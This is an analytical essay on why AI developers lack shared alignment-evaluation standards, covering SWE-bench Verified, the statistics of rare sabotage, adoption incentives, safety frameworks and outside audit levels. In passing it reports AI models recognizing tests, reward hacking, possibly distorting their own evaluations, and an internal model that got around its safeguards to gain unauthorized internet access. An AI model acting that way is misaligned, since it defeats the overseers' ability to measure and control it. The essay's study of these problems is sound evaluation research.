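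Staff then compare the new model's results with past scores, which a new test does not have. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a new model, gives an unusually open account of how developers choose benchmarks. It describes most benchmark suites as "inherited by convention", and treats popularity as a reasonable criterion because developers cannot compare scores on a test that no one else reports. The model's developers kept the most-reported benchmarks unless they were redundant, and dropped those that were both rarely reported and of low quality. A new alignment test therefore starts at a disadvantage however good it is, and each company would find it more useful if the others adopted it first.

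Launch deadlines also make thorough testing harder. Suppose a team plans ten runs of a test, a server fault spoils four, and everyone else is ready to launch. Repeating the four would delay the product for a slightly more precise number, so the team will probably report the six it has. An unfamiliar test is more likely to be dropped entirely, because a bad score shortly before launch could mean that the model is worse or that the test is broken. Without past scores, the staff can't easily tell which, and it's easiest to leave the test out of that release.

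Finally, someone has to decide how to respond to the results. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate stress-testing team criticized it. The stress-testing team could object, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed.

Safety teams elsewhere have a similar or weaker position, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine companies for the index on evidence up to early June 2026. OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

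There is a reasonable case for letting executives decide. They answer for the whole company, and a test can be wrong, like the one that failed every model because it stopped answering in verse during a medical emergency. But a shared test then has only as much force inside a company as the executives choose to give it, and a safety team that wants to add a test has to persuade the people whose launch it might delay.

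### The SWE-bench Verified case

Capability testing has had a common test of the kind that alignment lacks, and its history shows that a shared name can hide considerable differences between tests. Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, taking each problem from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the description and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. Many of these problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the reduced set as part of the company's work on tracking how well models can act on their own.

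Most leading developers later reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, but they didn't all run the same number of its 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 from Claude 4 onward. The research group Epoch AI uses 484 in its own runs, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. They left out tasks for mundane reasons, such as needing network access or requiring incompatible versions of other software.

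A model that solves 400 of 477 tasks scores 83.9%. On the full set of 500, its score could be anywhere from 80.0% (400/500), if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 84.6% (423/500), if it solved them all. A rival that scores 82% on all 500 tasks could therefore be ahead or behind.

The true error is probably much smaller than this range. Epoch AI calculated that dropping its 16 excluded tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect was 3.2 points, and models had already solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once. The number of tasks therefore matters far less than the harness, which changed o3-mini's score by 22 points. Readers could learn how little the excluded tasks matter only because Epoch AI, which is outside the companies, did the calculation.

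Developers also averaged their scores over different numbers of trials. OpenAI used four attempts per task for o3-mini with its internal tools, and Google used ten for Gemini 3. Anthropic used five for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6, and five again for Opus 4.7. For a model that solves about 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error of a single run is at most √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. Averaging over four trials halves this limit to 0.9 points, and averaging over 25 cuts it to about 0.4.

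Those are upper limits, but the differences between leading models were also small. Anthropic's results table for Opus 4.6 listed it at 80.8%, Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. Anthropic also tried a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times if possible and to write its own tests first. That raised its score to 81.4%, which would have put it ahead of Opus 4.5. Anthropic kept the lower score in the table, but the benchmark's rules didn't specify which prompt to use.

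### Abandoning one test and choosing another

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One hidden test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also recall details of some tasks or their published solutions, which suggests that this material was in their training data.

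Later scores support this criticism. A model that failed the 82 flawed tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. In September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%. Unless someone had repaired the tests by then, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks. Skill at guessing what a badly written test requires may explain some of these passes, but memory of the solutions probably contributed. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models.

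OpenAI recommended that everyone move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic reported scores on Pro but kept reporting them on Verified too. In a table of scores that R&D World (2026) compiled in June, Anthropic's Mythos 5 has 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has no score on Verified and 58.6% on Pro.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to July 8. A developer that had followed the recommendation immediately would have replaced its main coding test, only for OpenAI to withdraw the recommendation within five months.

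The audit is convincing, though a rival might note that OpenAI was more than 20 points behind on the test it rejected. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of them. A developer that abandons a shared test will often have done badly on it, but its objections may still be correct.

These episodes also give some idea of how much work it takes to switch tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how a nonprofit set up the new test. Its staff fixed faults in the software framework, reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 to check that their setup worked, and documented their hardware in case it affected the scores. When Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness for the old test, scores rose so much that it reran key models and removed earlier results from its main graph.

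Checking the tasks takes even more labor. OpenAI's original selection of the 500 tasks required about 5,100 individual reviews, with three engineers assigned to each candidate problem. The audit of 138 tasks had at least six reviewers per task, for a total of more than 800 reviews, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro added about 1,400 for its 286 suspect tasks. Few academic groups could pay for this work, and it would earn them less credit than a new benchmark. OpenAI had reason to pay because it uses such scores in its safety decisions.

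### No incidents in 100 runs

Unreported run counts matter more in alignment testing, because the most worrying behavior may be rare. Suppose a model sabotages its task with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no sabotage in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 3% chance of an incident, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is about 4.8%. A tester who sees none in 100 runs can therefore rule out only rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, when a fairly large number of runs produces no incidents, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of runs.

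| Independent runs with no incident | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 475 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 3% sabotage rate would be alarming in a widely used agent, since it means 30,000 incidents in a million similar tasks. A company that writes "we observed no sabotage" could have run the test five times or 3,000 times, so a standard should require companies to report the number of runs and the number of different scenarios. A hundred runs of one scenario are good evidence about that scenario but fairly weak evidence about others.

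Cutting the number of runs before a launch does more damage to a sabotage test than to a coding benchmark. Going from 25 trials to five makes a SWE-bench Verified score a little noisier. If a sabotage test has only one scenario and produces no incidents, the same cut raises the highest plausible sabotage rate from 11% to 45%, but the published result is still zero incidents.

### Normalization of deviance

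The sociologist Diane Vaughan used this term in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. The shuttle came back safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed their organization's rules, but their idea of what was normal changed.

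In AI testing, the equivalent would be a known departure from good practice, then a release that goes well, then a lower standard for the next release. Several documented cases fit part of this pattern.

Anthropic disclosed that its staff, "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyze the results. A misaligned model could have used this access to distort its own evaluation. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant, partly because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals of its own. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since that finding may have relied in part on tests the model had helped to fix. Anthropic also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

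In the same release, Opus 4.6 roughly reached the benchmark levels below which Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could automate a junior researcher's work. Anthropic still ruled it out, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do the job with current or near-future tools. Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risk to avoid depending on such subjective judgments, but published it only after the launch.

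As in the Challenger story, a warning sign appeared and experts explained why it was acceptable. The explanation may well have been right. The benchmarks were early proxies, meant to give a warning well before the real danger, and succeeding at short tasks is different from doing a researcher's job for months. Anthropic's openness counts in its favor, but it doesn't rule out normalizing warning signs, since NASA's engineers also discussed the damaged seals in formal reviews.

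The Future of Life Institute identified a case of late testing at OpenAI. It recommended that the company assess the risks of using a new model internally before doing so broadly, "rather than after". Several companies have also weakened their pledges to pause development, though competition may explain that better than habit.

There is also evidence against normalization. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In a culture like the one Vaughan described, incidents that ended without disaster would have made people more relaxed. Anthropic became more worried, though it still released the models.

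These cases don't establish that normalization is happening across the industry. Showing that would require following the same departure over several releases to see whether it became more frequent while the explanations got shorter. That is difficult when companies change their methods each time and report them in different ways. A written standard would help, because a company that committed to 25 runs and carried out five would have a visible shortfall to explain.

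### The case for changing methods

Developers can reply that they have to change their methods because models keep changing. Tests do quickly become too easy. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that a benchmark is already useless if the best model scores 80% at launch, and that the best score on a new one should be between 0.1% and 10%. Even a benchmark that starts with low scores may not stay useful for long. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After Opus 4.6 scored nearly perfectly on Anthropic's existing hacking tests, the company could no longer use them to track progress.

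Alignment tests become less useful in a different way. The ideal rate of sabotage is zero, so if every model scores zero, developers may have solved the problem or models may have learned to recognize the test. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company with its own coding benchmark, looked for signs that models knew they were being tested. It found them in 16.7% of trials with Claude Opus 4.8, 49.0% with the newer Fable 5, and only 2.0% with GPT-5.5. Agents that showed these signs also tended to look for existing solutions to copy, so recognizing a test may not always make a model behave better. Either way, a test that stays the same for years could end up measuring something different from what it first measured.

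This is a good reason to replace tasks and improve harnesses, but it doesn't justify changing the number of tasks or trials without saying so, or presenting old and new scores as if they were comparable. Epoch AI numbers each version of its test and publishes dated notes on what changed and whether it expects the change to affect scores. Developers could do the same without waiting for an outside tester to take over.

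Developers could also run the old and new versions of a test on the same model whenever they switch. OpenAI did something close to this when it reported o3-mini's scores in two harnesses. The difference between the two results would show how much of a later improvement came from the change in method. For a cheating test, at least one model in the comparison should cheat often, because if the rate is zero on both versions, nobody can tell whether they are equally strict.

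## Competition between developers

Even a developer with good testing habits may not want to adopt a shared test before its rivals do. It could face a coordination problem, a free-rider problem or both, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

Developers have a coordination problem when they would all gain from a common test but none would gain much from using it alone. Choosing a coding benchmark is mostly a problem of this kind. Each developer waits to see what the others pick, and once most have settled on a benchmark, the rest have good reason to use it too.

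Free riding is harder to solve. Suppose five companies agree to hold back any coding agent that tampers with its scorer in more than 5% of runs. If four of them keep the agreement, customers come to trust coding agents more. The fifth can break the agreement, release its own agent a month early, and still benefit from that trust. Any of the other four could see the same advantage in breaking the agreement.

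Getting developers to run a shared alignment test and publish their scores is mostly a coordination problem. If they are also expected to delay products that score badly, each has an incentive to free ride by releasing its own product on schedule while others delay theirs.

### A simple model of adoption

An example with invented numbers makes the difference clearer. Let s be the share of a developer's rivals that have already adopted a shared test. The developer's gain from adopting it too, compared with staying out, is

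V(s) = R + N·s − C − L·(1 − s)

- R is the benefit the developer gets whatever its rivals do, such as learning that its agent deletes other people's files before a customer finds out.
- N is the benefit of having comparable scores, which grows as more rivals adopt.
- C is the cost in staff, computing and delay.
- L is the business the developer loses to rivals that don't test, which shrinks as more of them adopt.

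With R = 1, N = 4, C = 3 and L = 2, the gain from adopting is 6s − 4, where s is the share of rivals that have adopted, so a company gains from adopting only if more than two thirds of its rivals have. The first company to adopt would lose 4, and a company that dropped out once everyone had adopted would lose 2, so universal refusal and universal adoption are both stable.

If there are five developers, each has four rivals and gains from adopting the shared standard only if at least three of them adopt it too. A group of four adopters would last, but in a group of three, each member would have only two adopting rivals and would be better off leaving.

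Free riding reduces the gain from adopting by F·s, where s is the share of rivals that have adopted and F is the advantage of staying out when all of them have. If F = 3, the gain becomes 3s − 4, which is negative however many rivals adopt.

| Share of rivals that have adopted | Gain from adopting, coordination only | Gain from adopting, with free riding |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −4 |
| Half | −1 | −2.5 |
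| Three quarters | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| All | 2 | −1 |

Every developer would still prefer universal adoption to universal refusal. If each developer's payoff is 0 when nobody adopts, it is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 when everybody does. But a developer that stays out while the rest adopt gets 3, so each is tempted to leave, and they all end up at 0.

If competition law allows it, a joint announcement can solve the coordination problem, because each company wants to keep its word once enough others have. To prevent free riding, something must also change the companies' incentives, such as a legal mandate or a purchasing requirement. The change can be fairly modest. If F fell from 3 to 1, a company would be better off adopting once more than 80% of its rivals had, and a joint announcement could work again.

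### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Developers have explained in their safety frameworks how rivals affect their decisions. These documents mostly concern safeguards and pauses, so they are better evidence about how developers would act on a bad result than about how they would run a shared test. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve company frameworks included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

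In April 2025, OpenAI made its requirements depend partly on competitors. It wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The clause may change, because OpenAI has been rewriting the whole framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

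Anthropic's earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, because if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

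In the section on misaligned AI, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' capabilities, propensities and monitoring in regular risk reports. It also expects to meet the stronger requirement it recommends for all developers, but does not guarantee this, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

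Anthropic also lists what it will do in particular competitive situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while the lead lasts |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
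| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two commitments fit the formula well. L is small when no rival is close, because Anthropic has little business to lose by waiting, and s is 1 when every rival is careful. The difficult case is a close race with at least one careless company, where Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The second commitment requires strong safety arguments from every rival at the frontier, so one careless company cancels it.

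Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A shared evaluation standard would provide some of that information. Without one, a company that promises to match careful rivals can rarely confirm that its rivals are careful, so the promise may never take effect.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. One of its reviewers described the companies' shared reasoning as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its reviewers share many of its concerns. But Anthropic's and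 OpenAI's own documents confirm that their commitments now depend on what competitors do.

One company's retreat can also encourage others. The research organization GovAI warned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thought that being honest about constraints was better than the company retaining promises it would not keep in practice. That seems right, since an empty promise would mislead rivals who relied on it.

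### How much of this is really competition?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that it might be impossible for any company to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high.

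The third reason is that weak tests make it hard for a developer to persuade its rivals to take on a burden. The rivals would need evidence they find convincing, and an ambiguous result from the developer's own private test is unlikely to be enough.

The evidence that competition forced Anthropic to loosen its commitment is weaker than Kaplan's remark suggests. Anthropic had introduced the safeguards its policy required up to then without waiting for other developers, and at what it considered reasonable cost. It also wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while careless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen". The company therefore acted on a forecast. The forecast may be correct, but a company that wants more freedom also has a motive to blame its rivals.

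OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards to gain unauthorized internet access. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down hurt them competitively.

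Developers will therefore sometimes accept a disadvantage that their competitors don't. OpenAI's private benefit from caution, R, had probably just risen sharply, because a company whose model has escaped its controls has its own reasons to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no such incident had prompted its delay. Both companies chose when to stop and on what terms, which is easier than promising in advance to stop whenever a shared test gives a bad result.

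In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access whether or not its rivals did the same, but he listed common safety standards among the steps that need coordination across the industry. The Future of Life Institute found that the companies' earlier statements of support for a possible pause also all depended on other companies stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and no company offered to go first.

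### Can one open company embarrass the rest?

Competition might also encourage developers to adopt shared tests. While every developer reports its own tests in its own way, none stands out as more transparent. Once one company submits to a shared test, it can present itself as more transparent than its rivals, and customers may start to suspect that those rivals are hiding something.

Amodei makes a broader version of this argument, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits who had joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media create similar pressure. He also accepts that commercial competition can weaken safety practices,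 and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

Amodei is defending his company's strategy with his own recollections, so this is fairly weak evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suggests that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as to improve their safety.

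The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence that one developer's example can influence others. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. METR and several governments were also promoting the idea, so Anthropic's example was only part of the cause. This kind of influence also seems limited. Companies copied the practice of publishing a framework, which takes little effort, but later weakened the pledges to pause that could have stopped a product launch.

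In the formula, embarrassment reduces F and could make it negative. If a company that stays out while everyone else adopts loses 2 instead of gaining 3, adopting is the better choice once more than half of its rivals have adopted. But the first company to adopt still loses 4, because silence isn't embarrassing when no one else has adopted. It needs some other reason to adopt, such as better recruits.

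### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave more precise versions of the argument in separate 1981 papers. They showed that companies may voluntarily reveal even bad results if buyers interpret silence sceptically enough.

Suppose four developers have measured cheating rates of 2%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Buyers know these four figures but not which developer has which. If no developer publishes its rate, buyers assume the average, 18%, for each. The developers at 2% and 10% would look better if they published, so they do. Buyers then know that the other two are at 20% and 40% and assume 30% for each, so the developer at 20% publishes too. Only the developer at 40% is left, and buyers can work out its rate.

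This chain of reasoning breaks if buyers don't know whether a company has run the test. Suppose that half of all developers have never run it, that their models would average 18%, and that the other half are spread evenly over the four rates above. A silent company may be hiding a 40% rate or may simply not have looked. If every tested developer except those at 40% publishes, buyers' best estimate for a silent company is

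(0.5 × 18% + 0.125 × 40%) / 0.625 = 22.4%

A developer whose actual figure is 40% would welcome an estimate of 22%. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test.

Buyers must also be able to trust and compare the numbers. A developer with a high cheating rate could switch to a stricter prompt and truthfully publish a low rate, as GPT-5's results on the impossible coding tasks showed. The disclosure argument therefore assumes much of what it is supposed to achieve, because buyers could not draw a reliable conclusion from a company's failure to publish until developers shared a method.

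Even then, the gain in reputation has to exceed the cost of testing and publishing, and buyers have to care about the result. They have little reason to pay for a low rate of sabotage if other people would suffer most of the harm.

The AI Safety Index provides a small real-world comparison. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, and they also received its four lowest scores. This is what one would expect if companies with bad news keep quiet, although not answering may itself have lowered their scores. Participation has grown. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the index, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest at first, whereas five of the nine took part this time.

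Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight models, arguing that companies that use them can build in their own safety controls. Whether or not this objection is sound, it shows that the disclosure argument can also fail when a company rejects the measure, because the company can then decline to report a score without necessarily looking as if it has something to hide.

### A proposed code for safety research

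In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) considers how a stricter standard of evidence could spread despite these incentives. The paper proposes a code of eight principles for researchers who make safety claims. Among other things, these researchers would have to report null results, disclose any access to models that outsiders lack, and have an independent team try to refute their major claims.

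In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so few of them, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. In a separate check of eight influential papers, Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but the accompanying table gives three of the four groups scores of 0.75 to 1 out of 2.

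Navaie's analysis of adoption starts from the same difficulty as the formula above, which is that a laboratory that adopts the code alone spends resources on documentation and hostile replication while its competitors work on new capabilities. Navaie calls this a "classic coordination failure", but it also seems to involve some free riding. Navaie concedes that the proposed remedies would not remove the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability.

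Navaie would begin with conferences and journals, which could refuse to publish major safety claims without replication materials and a report from an independent team. Medical journals already use publication as leverage with CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Research funders could also spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on grants for teams that try to refute prominent claims, so that no laboratory has to pay for checking its competitors' work. Navaie also proposes using regulation and procurement, but expects regulators to be too slow to start the process.

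Publication rules would probably influence academics more than frontier developers, because academics need to publish, while a company can put its results in a system card without a journal's approval. Grants for refutation look more promising. Outsiders with enough access to the model could use them to check a developer's published claims, even if the developer had not adopted the code.

### The burden on smaller developers

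Navaie also worries that heavy requirements could favor large companies, which already have the computing power, evaluators and private systems needed to meet them. Much of the cost of testing is fixed. A test program that cost $2 million a year would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 4% at one earning $50 million.

Suppose that, in the formula, adoption costs a small developer 6 instead of 3, relative to what it stands to gain. It would then lose by adopting even if every rival had adopted and free riding had no advantage. A standard that is stable among large companies might therefore never be worth adopting for small ones.

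Large developers may have a selfish reason to support strict standards, since the cost of meeting them would weigh more heavily on smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the company's own interests. However, Anthropic's policy recommends that whoever decides which developers must provide safety analyses try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work.

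However, exempting small companies lets larger developers point to rivals that don't test as a reason for not testing either. This matters little if the small companies' models are far behind the frontier, but a small company can also build a highly capable model. An exemption based on a model's capabilities would therefore be safer than one based on company size.

Navaie prefers helping smaller groups cover their costs. The proposals include shared test harnesses, free computing for people who check results, and conference staff who help authors prepare their materials. Independent teams could also verify a random sample of major claims. This would cost less in total than verifying all of them, and any laboratory could still be checked.

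Shared tools could also encourage larger developers to adopt a common standard. In the coordination version of the formula, lowering the cost of adoption from 3 to 2 reduces the share of rivals that must also adopt, for adoption to be worthwhile to a developer, from two thirds to half. In an industry of five companies, three adopters could then be enough to sustain the standard, rather than four.

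## Access, funding and trust in outside evaluators

Cheaper tools would not settle who runs the test. Even if every developer accepted the same prompt, harness and grader for the coding agent, readers would have only each company's word that it had tested the model it sells, reported every run and judged doubtful cases fairly. A shared standard therefore needs an evaluator that developers, customers and governments all trust, with enough access to notice when a company departs from the standard.

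Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

### An outside evaluation, step by step

An evaluator that wants to measure how often an unreleased coding agent edits its tests first signs a contract with the developer. Most such contracts are private, but OpenAI published excerpts from its own in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to the excerpts, the agreement's terms are confidential, so an evaluator would need permission to tell readers about an awkward restriction it had accepted.

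Evaluators rely on the developer for access. Most get only the access that ordinary users have, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some outside testers early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's private reasoning. Without that reasoning, an evaluator would struggle to tell whether a model behaved well because it was honest or because it had recognized the test. The version tested also matters, because if training continues after the evaluation, the results describe a model that nobody uses.

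Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators have complained of very short deadlines. Less time means fewer runs, which makes rare sabotage harder to rule out.

In the excerpts, OpenAI treats as confidential anything an evaluator discovers through a model, including any individual version or snapshot, that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. Suppose the evaluator finds that an early version cheats in 30% of runs, and OpenAI then retrains the model and releases a better version. The 30% figure stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to publish it. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would be obsolete by then.

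OpenAI's contracts also require its written approval before evaluators publish. The company says this is to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review. These documents show no sign that OpenAI has blocked a report for being unflattering. But a right of approval could distort the public record even if nobody altered a number. Suppose a model's true cheating rate is 10%, many evaluators each run it 100 times, and the developer approves only results at or below 10%. The published results would average about 8%.

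Anthropic's terms with METR are more helpful to readers. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can then at least give less weight to the findings that do.

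### Four levels of assurance

These differences make the phrase "independently evaluated" nearly useless by itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, mainly through its programming interface, with its reasoning and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
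| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more with partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its own release procedure | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to all models, decisions and relevant staff, plus continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
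| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

For the coding agent, an AAL-1 auditor could run its own cheating test but would rely mostly on the company's statements for everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor would also check that the model it tested is the one on sale and repeat some of the company's own tests. That should expose a company that tried four prompts and reported only the best result, provided the company kept honest records. The auditor would still assume that the company is not actively deceiving it, an assumption that AAL-3 mostly drops. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy parties as suspicious of each other as the United States and China.

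Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the current minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and they thought these might take until early and late 2027, respectively, even with heavy investment. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

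Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might carry out such audits, so they have some stake in the demand for them. The scale is still useful, because auditors must list what they took on trust. But it grades only the checking, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company had correctly run a misleading test for cheating. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check for this, but acknowledge that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI.

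### What other guidance covers

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report what claim they are testing, which model and harness they used, how many attempts and how much compute they allowed, and how they checked for problems such as reward hacking. Its examples show why a score alone is not enough. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after discounting successes that came from reward hacking. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 did not deliberately underperform on a test designed to tempt it to, but also found signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected it was in an alignment test.

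That checklist would suit a cheating test well, but in a footnote OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and propensity. The playbook also has no rules on payment or on who approves the text. For comparisons between models, OpenAI suggests a fixed harness, such as its own Codex CLI. Rivals might object, since GPT-5.2-Codex had scored about seven points higher in OpenAI's harness than in the one Anthropic used.

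The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, describes its members' practices in a report on third-party assessments, which explicitly sets no standard. Outside assessors may confirm a developer's work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. Supplying expertise is closer to contracting than to oversight. The forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to convince outsiders. The forum's limit is sensible security practice, but the developer decides what is necessary, and the assessor may not know what to ask for.

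Evaluators have written their own rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The forum issued a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, choose their own methods and refuse any payment that depends on the result. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters.

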